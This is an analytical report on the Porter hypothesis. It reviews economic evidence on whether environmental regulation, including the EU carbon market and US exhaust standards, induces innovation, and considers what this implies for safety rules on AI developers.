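# Do safety rules make firms invent safer technology? The Porter hypothesis and AI developers

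## What the Porter hypothesis claims, and what it would mean for AI

The Porter hypothesis is the claim that strict, well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate, and that the innovation can recover part of the cost of complying, all of it, or more. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed it for pollution rules in a short 1991 essay in *Scientific American*. He set out the full case in 1995 with Claas van der Linde, a management researcher at St. Gallen University in Switzerland. Until then, nearly all economists had assumed that pollution rules gave the public cleaner air or water at firms' expense. Lawmakers have since used the argument well beyond pollution, and several writers now apply it to AI developers.

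Part of the idea dates back to at least 1932, when the British economist John Hicks argued that firms look for inventions that use less of an input when its price rises. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning invention that happens because a rule, a price or the threat of paying damages made it worth more to the inventor. A firm that can dump its factory's waste into a river for free has little reason to develop a process that produces less waste. Such a process becomes valuable once the government charges for the waste or forbids it. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, a review of two decades of research, point out that this claim alone would not have been controversial. Porter added that the firm itself might end up better off.

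Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that economists, by holding technology fixed, wrongly concluded that any new constraint must raise a firm's costs. That would be true if the firm had already chosen the cheapest way to make its product, but they argued that real firms have many possible improvements, limited attention and a poor idea of what they waste. One of their cases is Dow Chemical, which had to close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater. Dow spent $250,000 on a redesign that used less caustic soda and recovered part of the waste as raw material, and it saved $2.4 million a year. Porter and van der Linde call such savings "innovation offsets".

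Porter and van der Linde give five reasons why a rule might set off such a search. First, it points managers to waste they had not measured. One maker of organic chemicals thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. Second, merely requiring firms to report can have a similar effect, and they cite the American law that makes more than 20,000 plants publish their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals. Third, a rule makes firms more certain that investing in cleaner technology will be worthwhile. Fourth, it puts pressure on a complacent organisation, much as a strong competitor does. Fifth, while the new technology is still expensive, a rule stops rivals from gaining ground by skipping the investment. They add that offsets will sometimes be incomplete, especially early on, and that regulation is then necessary simply to get the cleaner environment.

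Under the Porter hypothesis, strictness also helps. A firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter at the end of the pipe, but a strict rule pushes it to redesign the product or the process, which is where the savings are. On this view, the net cost of a rule can fall as the rule gets stricter.

### Three versions and a worked example

The economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer separated three versions of the Porter hypothesis that readers had treated as one. In the weak version, regulation increases innovation aimed at reducing the regulated harm. In the narrow version, flexible rules induce more innovation than rules that prescribe a method. In the strong version, the induced innovation often more than repays the firm's cost of complying.

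An invented example shows how far apart the weak and strong versions are. Suppose a rule would cost a firm 10 a year if it bought equipment already on the market. The rule leads its engineers to look for something better, and they invent a process that meets the requirement for 4, including research costs. The process also saves 3 on materials elsewhere in the plant.

| How the firm complies | Cost of complying | Saving elsewhere | Net cost |
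|---|---|---|---|
| Existing equipment | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The invention | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The invention, with a larger saving | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The invention, with cheaper compliance | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In the second row, the weak version holds because the rule produced an invention that nobody would otherwise have made. The strong version fails because the firm is still 1 worse off than if there had been no rule, though 9 better off than if it had bought the equipment. For the strong version to hold, the saving elsewhere has to exceed the cost of complying, as it does in the last two rows. A rule that named the existing equipment would illustrate the narrow version, since the firm would pay 10 whatever its engineers discovered, and they would have no reason to look.

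The table also shows why the strong version is harder to believe. If the process saves 3, the firm was right not to invest in it before the rule, because it would have spent 4 to gain 3. If the process saves 5, it would have earned the firm 1 even without the rule, so it is unclear why the firm had not already invested in it.

### The objection, and three replies

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) objected in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, published in the same journal issue as Porter and van der Linde's article, that a firm seeking profit will make a profitable invention without being forced to. They accepted that offsets exist but regarded them as special cases, tiny beside the cost of controlling pollution. According to their figures, as given in the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, American spending on pollution control came to $102 billion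 in 1992, against estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. They added that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the country, it would be hard not to find some that had gained. They also heard from officials at Dow and three other firms on Porter and van der Linde's list that environmental protection was a significant net cost to the company overall.

*Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, an earlier critique from Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute where the three critics worked, adds that even a sensible firm will miss some good inventions, because searching for them costs money. The firm stops looking when the expected cost exceeds the expected gain. When a rule later leads a firm to one of those inventions, an assessment of the rule should also count the searches it forced that found nothing.

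Porter and van der Linde had broader evidence as well as anecdotes. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Green Lights programme, firms agreed to examine their electricity use in return for advice, and nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years. A study of 29 chemical plants found 181 changes that reduced waste at the source, of which only one raised costs on balance. But the study counted only changes that firms made, not ideas they rejected as too expensive, and the plants cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. Porter and van der Linde also complained that cost studies leave out benefits that are hard to count. They may be right, but offsets would have covered the 1992 bill only if the estimate of those offsets was too low by a factor of more than fifty.

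Ambec and colleagues mention that very uneven returns to research could reconcile the cases with the totals. A few firms can recover everything they spent while the average firm does not.

Theorists have worked out why a firm might not pursue a profitable invention. The simplest explanation is that managers procrastinate. The cost and trouble of an innovation come now, while the benefit comes later, perhaps after the manager has moved on. A manager who gives too much weight to the present keeps postponing a profitable project, and a rule with a deadline ends the delay.

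In a second account, plant managers know what a new technology would cost, but the head office does not. The managers can exaggerate the cost and keep the difference as a larger budget or bonus, which makes some worthwhile projects look too expensive to approve. In the model that Ambec and colleagues describe, regulation reduces how much managers can extract this way, and the firm gains if this saving exceeds the cost of complying.

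The third reply is about research that rivals can copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three firms could use a cleaner technology that would cost 6 to develop, would be worth 4 to each firm that used it, and could be copied for free. No firm will pay 6 to get 4, so each waits for the others, although the technology would be worth 12 to the three together. A rule that requires all three to use it makes waiting pointless, and if they split the cost, each spends 2 and gets 4. Even Resources for the Future grants that firms do too little research when others can take the results, though it would rather subsidise the research than regulate.

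These models show that the strong version is possible, but not how often it is true. Critics had also asked why officials should be able to spot opportunities that managers had missed. In all three models, the official needs to know only what result to demand, and the firm finds the method. This answer doesn't apply when the regulator writes the method into the rule.

### Kinds of rule, and kinds of response

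A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on grams of pollutant per mile, and leaves the method to the firm. A design standard prescribes the device, process or document the firm must use or produce. Porter and van der Linde object strongly to design standards, including American laws that demand the "best available" technology, because a firm that installs the approved device has nothing more to do. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a synopsis of the research for policymakers, Hart (2018) agrees that such laws can spread the best existing technology without improving it, and gives American rules on chlorine in paper-making as an example. But a firm that has met a performance standard also has no reason to go further, so Porter and van der Linde prefer pollution taxes and tradable permits, under which every further reduction earns money.

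A technology-forcing standard is one that existing technology cannot meet when the government sets it. It is usually a performance standard with a deadline, and the stock example is the exhaust limit that brought the catalytic converter into American cars. The important feature of such a rule is its stringency, meaning how far and how fast it requires firms to improve on what they do now. A rule that every firm already meets is not stringent at all, but a rule can also fail by being too stringent. Hart finds that firms innovate when they expect compliance to be expensive and can see a technical route that would make it cheaper. If they see no such route, they do something else, such as lobby, sue or move production abroad.

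Firms can also respond to a rule without inventing anything. They can adopt technology that already exists, or they can spend money on compliance, such as paperwork, audits and off-the-shelf equipment, without producing anything new. Porter and van der Linde define innovation so broadly, including even how a firm markets a product, that their evidence doesn't separate invention from adoption and compliance spending. The Green Lights projects were adoption, since efficient lamps were already on sale. Aristech Chemical responded with invention when it faced a limit on benzene from its tar tanks. It developed a way to remove the benzene at the first step of processing, which saved $3.3 million where others had expected to buy costly gas blankets for the tanks. The American law on cleaning up toxic sites is an extreme case of spending without invention. Legal and administrative costs made up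 88 percent of what insurers paid out on claims under it between 1986 and 1989.

The usual measures of innovation do not distinguish these very well. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2010), in the working-paper version of *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, explain that researchers mostly count either research spending, which goes into invention, or patents, which come out of it. A research budget rises whether or not the research works, and a firm can book routine compliance testing under it. A patent does record something new, but many inventions are never patented because, according to Resources for the Future, patents cost money, often protect only a narrow claim, and reveal to competitors how the invention works. The gap is likely to be wide in AI, because patent counts miss safety methods that a developer publishes in a research paper or keeps to itself. Neither measure shows whether the harm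 went down, or whether the rule was the cause.

### From pollution to AI

This report considers three kinds of requirements for AI developers. Testing rules require a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities or forbidden output, usually before release, and often to report the results. Liability makes a developer pay people its system harms. Security duties require a developer to protect its users' data or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run. For the weak version of the hypothesis to hold, these requirements would have to lead to safety innovation, meaning new methods that make an AI system less likely to cause harm or make the danger easier to measure.

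How these rules fit the older categories depends on their details. A rule that requires only a test and a report is a design standard. If the model has to pass the test before release, the rule becomes a performance standard. That standard is only as good as the test, because a developer can improve the score without improving the safety it stands for, which is called test gaming. Liability puts a price on harm without prescribing a method, so it is the closest of the three to a pollution tax.

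Porter and van der Linde's main reason for expecting offsets applies only partly to AI. They held that pollution is waste, material the firm paid for and failed to use, so cutting it tends to cut costs. Some AI failures are similar. For example, a coding assistant that ignores instructions is both a hazard and a bad product, so fixing it pleases customers. But a model that helps a stranger plan an attack wastes none of the developer's resources, and preventing such help brings in little revenue. Competition already pushes developers to fix the first kind of failure, so a rule against it may add little. A rule against the second kind may add a great deal, but the developer should not expect much financial return.

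*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest case for applying the hypothesis to AI. Abiri disputes the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win a technological race, and uses the hypothesis to challenge the premise that oversight slows developers down. He cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a scheme for testing new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent and helped participants raise money. He also reports that IBM more than halved the time it took to clear data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. He concedes that badly designed rules do hold firms back, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank banking law, whose cost he puts at more than $50 billion a year.

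Most of this evidence bears on whether firms can afford the rules. Quicker authorisation and easier fundraising are good for firms, but they are not new safety methods, and the IBM figures are the company's account of its own programme. Abiri's environmental evidence is more relevant and more disputed. He credits California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the electric-car revolution and with Tesla. Hart considers the same mandate an example of overreach that produced a decade of lobbying and litigation and little new vehicle development before the state scaled it back. They are partly looking at different decades. But Abiri also takes a large review of statistical studies as consistent support, while Hart quotes the same review's finding of "considerable heterogeneity".

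Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, are sceptical, mainly because regulators can know so little. The European Union's first proposal for an AI Act, in 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not contain the words "large language model" or "generative". They draw a parallel with nuclear power. Dozens of reactor designs were under consideration in the 1950s, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors became the standard, though even at the time few people thought they were the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis fear that regulation could do the same to AI. A limit on the size of models, for instance, might block the research that would make models easier to control.

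Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict in advance only harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and leave the rest mostly to liability. But a developer bears the damages while capturing only part of the benefit of a breakthrough, so heavy liability leads to too little innovation, while light liability lets firms rush products to market at other people's risk. The nuclear story is evidence against having regulators approve designs, but much weaker evidence against rules that set a result. Bryan and Teodoridis expect rules about goals to work better than rules about methods, which is the narrow Porter hypothesis. Abiri, who holds that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do, would presumably accept it.

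*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) examines when regulation of digital technology could have Porter's effect. It comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose project had support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators. The paper found very little research on the question, but it draws several conditions from the wider literature. The rule has to correct a real market failure. Firms need a credible alternative to move to, because making the present technology more expensive does not create a better one. The rule has to be moderately strict, because one that is too loose costs money and changes nothing, while one that is too strict makes firms give up. Firms should also be free to choose how they comply.

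Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, clearly meet the first condition, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. The other conditions are harder to meet. A regulator can measure carbon and tighten the limit each year, but Meyers and de Streel note that the harms of digital technology can seldom be measured by one number. Without such a number, it is difficult to judge how strict a rule is, or whether a company has invented something or only written a good report. They cite the EU's data-protection law as a warning. Lawmakers hoped it would build a European industry in privacy technology, but the United States now leads in that field.

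The weak version matters most for public safety. People whom an AI system might injure benefit if a rule leads someone to find a better safeguard, whether the developer finishes the year 1 ahead or 1 behind. If preventing the harm is worth 20 to the public, the rule in the worked example is worth having even at a cost of 10. It is much better value at a net cost of 1, and other developers and countries are more likely to adopt a safeguard if it is cheap.

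The strong version matters for whether a rule gets passed and stays in force. A developer that expected to profit from the rule would have no reason to lobby against it, and a government worried about falling behind a rival country would have no reason to hold back. But Resources for the Future observed in the debate over Porter's essay that industries seldom ask for tough regulation, which is odd if it usually raises their profits. Meyers and de Streel advise lawmakers not to use innovation to justify rules meant for another purpose, such as protecting consumers. If a government promises developers that a safety rule will be profitable and it isn't, they can use that to argue for repeal.

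## Does environmental regulation raise innovation on average?

Porter and van der Linde's cases show that a rule can lead a firm to a profitable invention, but not how often that happens. To find out, economists have compared large numbers of firms and industries under stricter and laxer rules. These comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what a regulated firm would have invented without the rule, and unregulated firms usually differ from regulated ones in other ways. For example, a steelmaker faces more pollution rules than an instrument maker and does less research, but it might do just as little research without the rules.

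### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer's *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) was one of the earliest broad tests, using data on American manufacturing from 1975 to 1991. They measured the strictness of regulation by each industry's spending on pollution control, as reported in a Census Bureau survey. Industries that spent more on pollution control did less research than others, because high-technology industries tend to pollute little. Jaffe and Palmer then compared each industry with itself in other years, controlling for its size, government-funded research and trends common to all industries, and found the opposite relationship. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 1 percent, its research spending rose by about 0.15 percent the following year. The number of successful patent applications did not change measurably.

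The response varied widely by industry. In eight of the 24 industries, research clearly rose under both measures of past compliance spending that Jaffe and Palmer used. The response in electronic components was at least five times the average, while research clearly fell in fabricated metal products. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether such differences were real or an accident of the data.

Jaffe and Palmer suggest that research might rise without a rise in patents because the extra research may have been unproductive, or may have produced ways of complying that could not be patented. Their patent figures were also crude. The patent office sorts inventions by technology, so a fuel-injection controller developed by General Motors would probably count towards the electronics industry. And because they counted patents of every kind, a modest rise in pollution-control inventions could easily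 have been hidden in the total. Studies that count only environmental patents do find an effect. Lanjouw and Mody, whose work Jaffe and Palmer discuss, found that such patents increased one to two years after compliance costs did. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009) reports in its literature review that Brunnermeier and Cohen later found a small positive link in American data.

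A more serious problem is endogeneity, which arises when the supposed cause depends partly on the effect. A firm's compliance spending depends both on the rule and on how cleverly the firm responds to it. In the earlier worked example, two firms faced the same rule, but one spent 10 on existing equipment and the other spent only 4 after inventing something better. Measured by compliance spending, the inventor seems to have faced a rule less than half as strict, which would hide some of the effect of regulation on invention. The error can also exaggerate the effect, because an industry with money to spare may buy pollution equipment and hire researchers for reasons unrelated to any rule.

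### A survey of 4,000 plants

Lanoie and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by surveying managers rather than by using compliance costs. In early 2003, researchers wrote to almost 17,000 manufacturing plants in Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway and the United States, and about a quarter replied. The questions covered every step in Porter's argument: the rules, environmental research, changes in pollution, and profits.

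Plants that described their rules as very strict were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have a budget for environmental research than plants under moderately strict rules. That is a large difference, since only 9 percent of all the plants had such a budget. Having one also made a plant more likely to report a profit. Multiplying the two effects, Lanoie and colleagues estimate that strict rules raised the probability of a profit by 1.8 percentage points through research. But strict rules also directly lowered it by 7.8 points, so research offset a little under a quarter of the loss. They conclude that there is strong support for the weak version of the hypothesis and no support for the strong version.

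Both halves of this calculation are open to doubt. Managers whose plants are losing money may be more likely to call the rules very strict, which would exaggerate the harm. Profitable plants can also better afford research, so profits may lead to research budgets as well as result from them. To account for this, Lanoie and colleagues predicted each plant's research from the share of plants in the same industry and country that had a research budget. But a boom in, say, the German chemical industry could raise both that share and a German chemical plant's profits. The link from research to business performance was also not statistically significant when they measured performance by shipments instead of profits.

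It is unclear whether the public gained from the research. Strict rules had no detectable effect on a plant's total research spending, so some plants may have moved money from other projects into environmental research. Jaffe and Palmer did find a rise in total research, and neither dataset is enough to settle the disagreement. Plants under strict rules also reported bigger environmental improvements, but plants with environmental research budgets did not. Lanoie and colleagues suggest that the benefits may come later, or that the research helped plants reach the same target more cheaply. A safety research budget at an AI company would likewise be poor evidence that its models had become safer.

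### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's carbon market is closer to an experiment. Since 2005 it has capped the emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants. Operators must surrender permits to cover their emissions, and can trade permits with one another. To limit administrative costs, the EU included only large plants. A steel plant is covered if it can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour, and a glassworks if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two similar firms can therefore face different rules because one has a plant just above the threshold and the other has plants just below it.

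Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this. For each regulated firm, they looked for unregulated firms in the same country and the same narrowly defined industry, with a similar age, turnover and patent record before 2005. They matched 3,428 of the 5,568 regulated firms in their data to 4,373 unregulated ones. They then compared the change in each group's low-carbon patent filings at the European Patent Office between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the rising price of oil, cancels out.

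Most firms never file a patent, so ordinary averages are misleading. Calel and Dechezleprêtre instead calculated how many patents they would have to subtract from each regulated firm, without going below zero, to make the regulated and unregulated groups look alike, and found that it was two. The matched regulated firms filed 316 low-carbon patents in the five years, 84 more than the roughly 232 they would have filed without the carbon market.

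| Method | Extra low-carbon patents | Increase among the regulated firms | Increase in all low-carbon filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 585 | 36.5% | 2.6% |
| Matched firms only | 84 | 36.2% | 0.38% |
| Matched result applied to all regulated firms | 183 | 9.1% | 0.83% |

The first row compares regulated firms with all others, without matching. Low-carbon patents grew by 125 percent among regulated firms and by 65 percent among the others. Attributing the whole difference to the carbon market would give more than three times as many extra patents as the matched comparison does.

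The estimate drops from 36 percent for the matched firms to 9 percent for all regulated firms because the matched sample mostly leaves out the big inventors. The matched firms filed only 316 of the 2,189 low-carbon patents that regulated firms filed in those years. To get the 9 percent figure, Calel and Dechezleprêtre assume that each of the other firms also added two patents. A company with hundreds of patents might have added many more, or none. The 36 percent estimate is therefore better supported, but it applies to firms that invent little.

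The carbon market accounts for only about 2 percent of the growth in low-carbon patents after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 other companies likely to supply or buy the technology, and found no convincing effect on them. The incentive was weak, since the permit price averaged about 10 euros a tonne and was closer to zero much of the time. Low-carbon research did not displace other work, since the matched firms' other patents rose by 1.9 percent. Calel and Dechezleprêtre add that industry-level figures would probably not have revealed such a small effect. Jaffe and Palmer's failure to find a change in total patents is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

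A rise in patents doesn't show whether firms also adopted technology that already existed. In *Adopt or Innovate*, Calel (2020) tested for both by comparing 403 regulated British firms with 446 unregulated ones. The matching was stricter because it accounted for the earlier British climate policies each firm had faced, and Calel fixed the list of pairs before looking at the results. The regulated firms raised their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20 to 30 percent. But their emissions per pound of revenue did not fall relative to the other firms, as they should have if the regulated firms had also installed cleaner equipment on a large scale. The estimate is a rise, though it depends on a handful of unusual firms.

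So invention increased, but adoption apparently did not. Under earlier trading schemes in the United States for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and lead in petrol, firms did the opposite, installing equipment that was already on sale and inventing very little. Calel suggests this was because governments had regulated those pollutants for years before trading began, and engineers had already developed the equipment. Carbon dioxide was a newer concern, with fewer finished solutions to buy. If that is right, a rule is more likely to produce invention when the problem it addresses is new, as AI safety seems to be.

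Calel describes the estimates as "more suggestive than definitive", since very few firms patent low-carbon technology and the size of the effect changes with the method. The evidence on adoption is also indirect, because emissions per pound of revenue rise when a firm cuts its prices, even if its equipment stays the same. Estimates for the whole market, which Calel and Dechezleprêtre review, put the reduction in emissions between 2005 and 2007 at about 3 to 6 percent. Much of that probably came from power companies running gas-fired stations ahead of coal-fired ones, which requires no invention or new equipment.

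### Do the savings cover the costs?

The strong version has less support. By Palmer, Oates and Portney's figures for 1992, innovation recovered less than 2 percent of American spending on pollution control. Lanoie and colleagues' estimates imply that innovation offset nearly a quarter of the amount by which regulation lowered firms' probability of making a profit. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but both leave most of the loss uncovered.

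Studies of productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, are more mixed. Lanoie and colleagues report that most older studies found that regulation reduced it. One found that sulphur rules slowed productivity growth by 43 percent in the 1970s. But some later studies found that oil refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air-pollution rules, and that productivity in Mexican food processing rose with the strictness of regulation.

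Studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers the evidence inconclusive and notes that results differ between studies of firms, industries and countries. Strict rules may drive weak firms out of business and shift production to stronger ones. The country's average productivity then rises even though no single firm has become more productive. A study that follows only the surviving firms will miss both this effect and the losses of the firms that closed.

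Many of the studies conflict, but counting how many found a benefit and how many did not, known as vote-counting, can be very misleading. Calel's British estimate was 0.415 extra low-carbon patents per firm per year, or about two over five years, almost exactly what Calel and Dechezleprêtre had found across Europe. But the British sample was small, and the estimate narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Vote-counting would record one study for the hypothesis and one against, although their estimates are nearly the same.

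A meta-analysis can do better by combining the sizes of the estimates and giving more weight to the precise ones. It can still suffer from publication bias, since striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. The risk is greatest with small samples, in which only an unusually large estimate will be statistically significant. Calel's range of plausible values, for example, runs from 0.09 extra patents a year to almost 12. If journals published only the small studies whose estimates fell near the top of such a range, an average of the published results would greatly exaggerate the effect.

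*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 103 publications. Abiri and Hart disagree about how to read it, and Hart's reading is safer. Cohen and Tubb begin by observing that "little consensus exists" on whether regulation produces innovations that raise profits. They also study the competitiveness of firms and countries, which concerns the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. Even a uniformly positive result would not show whether rules lead to new safety technology, because firms and countries can become more competitive for many other reasons.

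### Does flexibility help?

The narrow version of the hypothesis, that flexible rules induce more innovation than prescriptive ones, has had the fewest direct tests. Jaffe and Palmer could not test it because nearly all American pollution rules of their period effectively prescribed the method as well as the goal. Even where the law set only a limit on emissions, regulators usually based the limit on a particular technology, and firms that installed that technology got their permits more easily.

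Lanoie and colleagues asked managers how important different kinds of rule were to their plants. Plants that considered performance standards important were more likely to have an environmental research budget. Technology standards, which prescribe the equipment, had no clear effect. Porter would predict this difference. But pollution taxes, which leave firms the most freedom, had no clear effect either. Lanoie and colleagues suspect that governments set most of them too low to matter.

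The contrast is less certain than it looks. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is due to chance. Lanoie and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of standard differed in their effect on pollution and found only a weakly significant difference, but they report no such test for research. Other economists have also drawn different conclusions from the same survey. Arimura and colleagues found that no particular kind of rule mattered, while Johnstone and Labonne found some evidence that taxes encouraged environmental research and that technology standards discouraged it.

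Flexibility may also reduce invention in some cases. A firm that is free to choose how it complies will choose the cheapest method, which is usually to buy an adequate technology if one is already on sale. Power companies under the American sulphur scheme could comply by switching to low-sulphur coal, and many did. Calel points out that economists rightly regard this as a success because the companies met the cap at low cost, but it did not succeed in encouraging invention. Flexibility should help inventors most when the existing options are expensive or inadequate, which depends on how strict the rule is and how mature the technology is.

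### How the three versions stand

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is probably true on average, though the effect is often small. The best evidence comes from the European carbon market, where regulated firms invented more than similar firms that an arbitrary threshold left unregulated, even though the carbon price was low. The survey of plants supports the same conclusion, but it relies on managers' own descriptions.

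The strong version is very likely false as a general claim about firms. Some firms gain overall, as Porter and van der Linde's cases show, and a country might benefit even if its firms don't. But a government should expect regulated firms to bear a net cost.

The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis remains unproven. Some evidence supports preferring performance standards to rules that prescribe equipment, but much less supports the broader idea that giving firms more freedom always leads to more invention.

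All these findings concern ordinary regulation, most of which firms could meet with technology they already had or could buy. The average effect of such rules is weak evidence about the effect of a standard that no existing product can meet. The best-known standard of that kind limited car exhaust, and Jaffe and Palmer's figures exclude the cost of meeting it because the Census Bureau asked only about pollution from factories.

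## Two US mandates of 1970: clean exhaust and airbags

In 1970 the US government gave carmakers two orders that no car on sale could meet. Congress told them to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent within about five years. The Department of Transportation told them to protect people in a crash even if they did not fasten a seat belt, which in practice meant airbags. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) treats the two orders as a nearly ideal natural experiment, because the same companies faced both at the same time. About 85 percent of 1975 models had a catalytic converter, but airbags stayed rare until about 1990.

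### Clean exhaust

A petrol engine burns its fuel incompletely, so its exhaust contains unburnt hydrocarbons and poisonous carbon monoxide. The engine's heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which react with hydrocarbons in sunlight to form smog.

Before 1970, carmakers dealt with these gases mainly by adjusting the engine. They met California's first exhaust limits, for 1966 models, with changes such as better spark control and preheated air. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer working in the United States, had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol soon ruined the device.

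The government accused the carmakers and their trade association of colluding to keep clean technology off the market. They settled in 1969, before any court ruled on the charge. According to a history of air-quality policy from MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement barred carmakers from exchanging unpublished material on pollution controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission limits.

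The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, compared with 1970 models, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*, explain that Congress based the limits on health rather than cost and deliberately set them stricter than existing technology could meet. A car had to meet the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, and a carmaker risked a fine of up to $10,000 for every car it sold that did not. The table gives the federal limits in grams per mile.

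| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car before any controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| Limit for 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original requirement for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Actual limit for 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Actual limit for 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy". In 1973 Chrysler told newspaper readers that the rules could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of buying and running a car, and the oil company Mobil called them a $66 billion mistake. Both companies argued for milder limits that California had proposed. But Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, whom Johnson quotes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, supported the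 law because he thought buyers would never choose to pay more for a cleaner car.

### How the converter works

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust pipe. It contains a ceramic honeycomb, or a bed of pellets in General Motors' early design, thinly coated with platinum and similar metals. In the first type, the oxidation catalyst, the metal helps carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. This type does little about nitrogen oxides, because breaking them down requires removing oxygen.

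The three-way catalyst, which arrived around 1980, reduces all three pollutants. It uses the carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel to strip the oxygen from the nitrogen oxides, leaving nitrogen. This works only when the engine gets almost exactly as much air as it needs to burn its fuel, about 14.7 kilograms for each kilogram of petrol. With too much air, the nitrogen oxides remain, and with too much fuel, the other two pollutants do. An ordinary carburettor could not hold that ratio, so carmakers added an oxygen sensor to the exhaust and a computer that kept correcting the fuel supply.

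The exhaust limits were a performance standard, and some firms tried to meet them without catalytic converters. Honda doubted that converters would last or that there would be enough platinum, so it designed an engine that burned its fuel more cleanly. Mazda used a rotary engine. Chrysler thought converters might cause fires and relied on electronic control of the fuel mixture until 1977, when tighter limits forced it to adopt converters. Most large carmakers adopted much the same equipment in the end, but they had tested several alternatives first. Johnson adds that the standards led engineers to reconsider combustion itself, rather than just capturing what came out of the engine.

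Carmakers could not make the converter work on their own, because a few tanks of leaded petrol would ruin it. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, which obliged the oil industry to supply it. The Cato Institute's *EPA's Faustian Bargain* argues that lawmakers did this to protect the converters rather than children's health. The requirement began the removal of lead from American petrol, which turned out to be one of the law's largest benefits.

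Much of the invention also came from suppliers. The American carmakers worked mainly with firms such as Engelhard, which made catalysts, and Corning, which made the ceramic that held them. American Motors, the smallest of the main American carmakers, bought much of its technology from outside. This spared it a large research budget, but it had to accept more or less whatever price the suppliers asked.

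### Delays and costs

The EPA could postpone the 1975 limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and failed. To decide, it needed to know what was technically possible, but the 1969 settlement had stopped the carmakers from sharing their research. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls the result an information vacuum. The EPA made its own assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. It had reason to question the industry's good faith, since Chrysler was spending only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford.

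In 1973 the EPA granted a delay, but it set interim limits for 1975 that were about half those for 1974. Carmakers could have met them without catalytic converters, but their cars would have used more fuel, and the oil crisis had made buyers care about fuel economy. Most therefore installed converters. In 1977 Congress postponed the full limit for hydrocarbons to 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide to 1981. It also loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Even then, the EPA let about a third of petrol cars exceed the carbon monoxide limit in 1981 and 1982.

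The rule therefore achieved most of what Congress had asked for, five or six years late. It probably also made the three-way catalyst arrive much sooner. Myers was right that few drivers would have chosen to pay for one, since they breathe only a tiny share of their own car's exhaust.

Chen and colleagues collected several estimates of the equipment's cost, which range from about $875 to $1,350 per car for 1981 models, in 2002 prices. In the EPA's own comparison, carmakers' forecasts had ranged from half to 2.4 times the eventual cost, while the EPA's were within about 20 percent of it.

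The first converters may have saved drivers money, with estimates of the net saving ranging from $65 to $310 per car. This was probably because the converter cleaned the exhaust, so engineers could again tune engines to use less fuel. Unleaded petrol also made spark plugs and exhaust pipes last longer. Porter would count the saving as an innovation offset, but it went to drivers rather than to the firms that had to comply. Chen and colleagues give no similar saving for the more elaborate equipment of 1981. The exhaust standards are good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis but not for the strong one.

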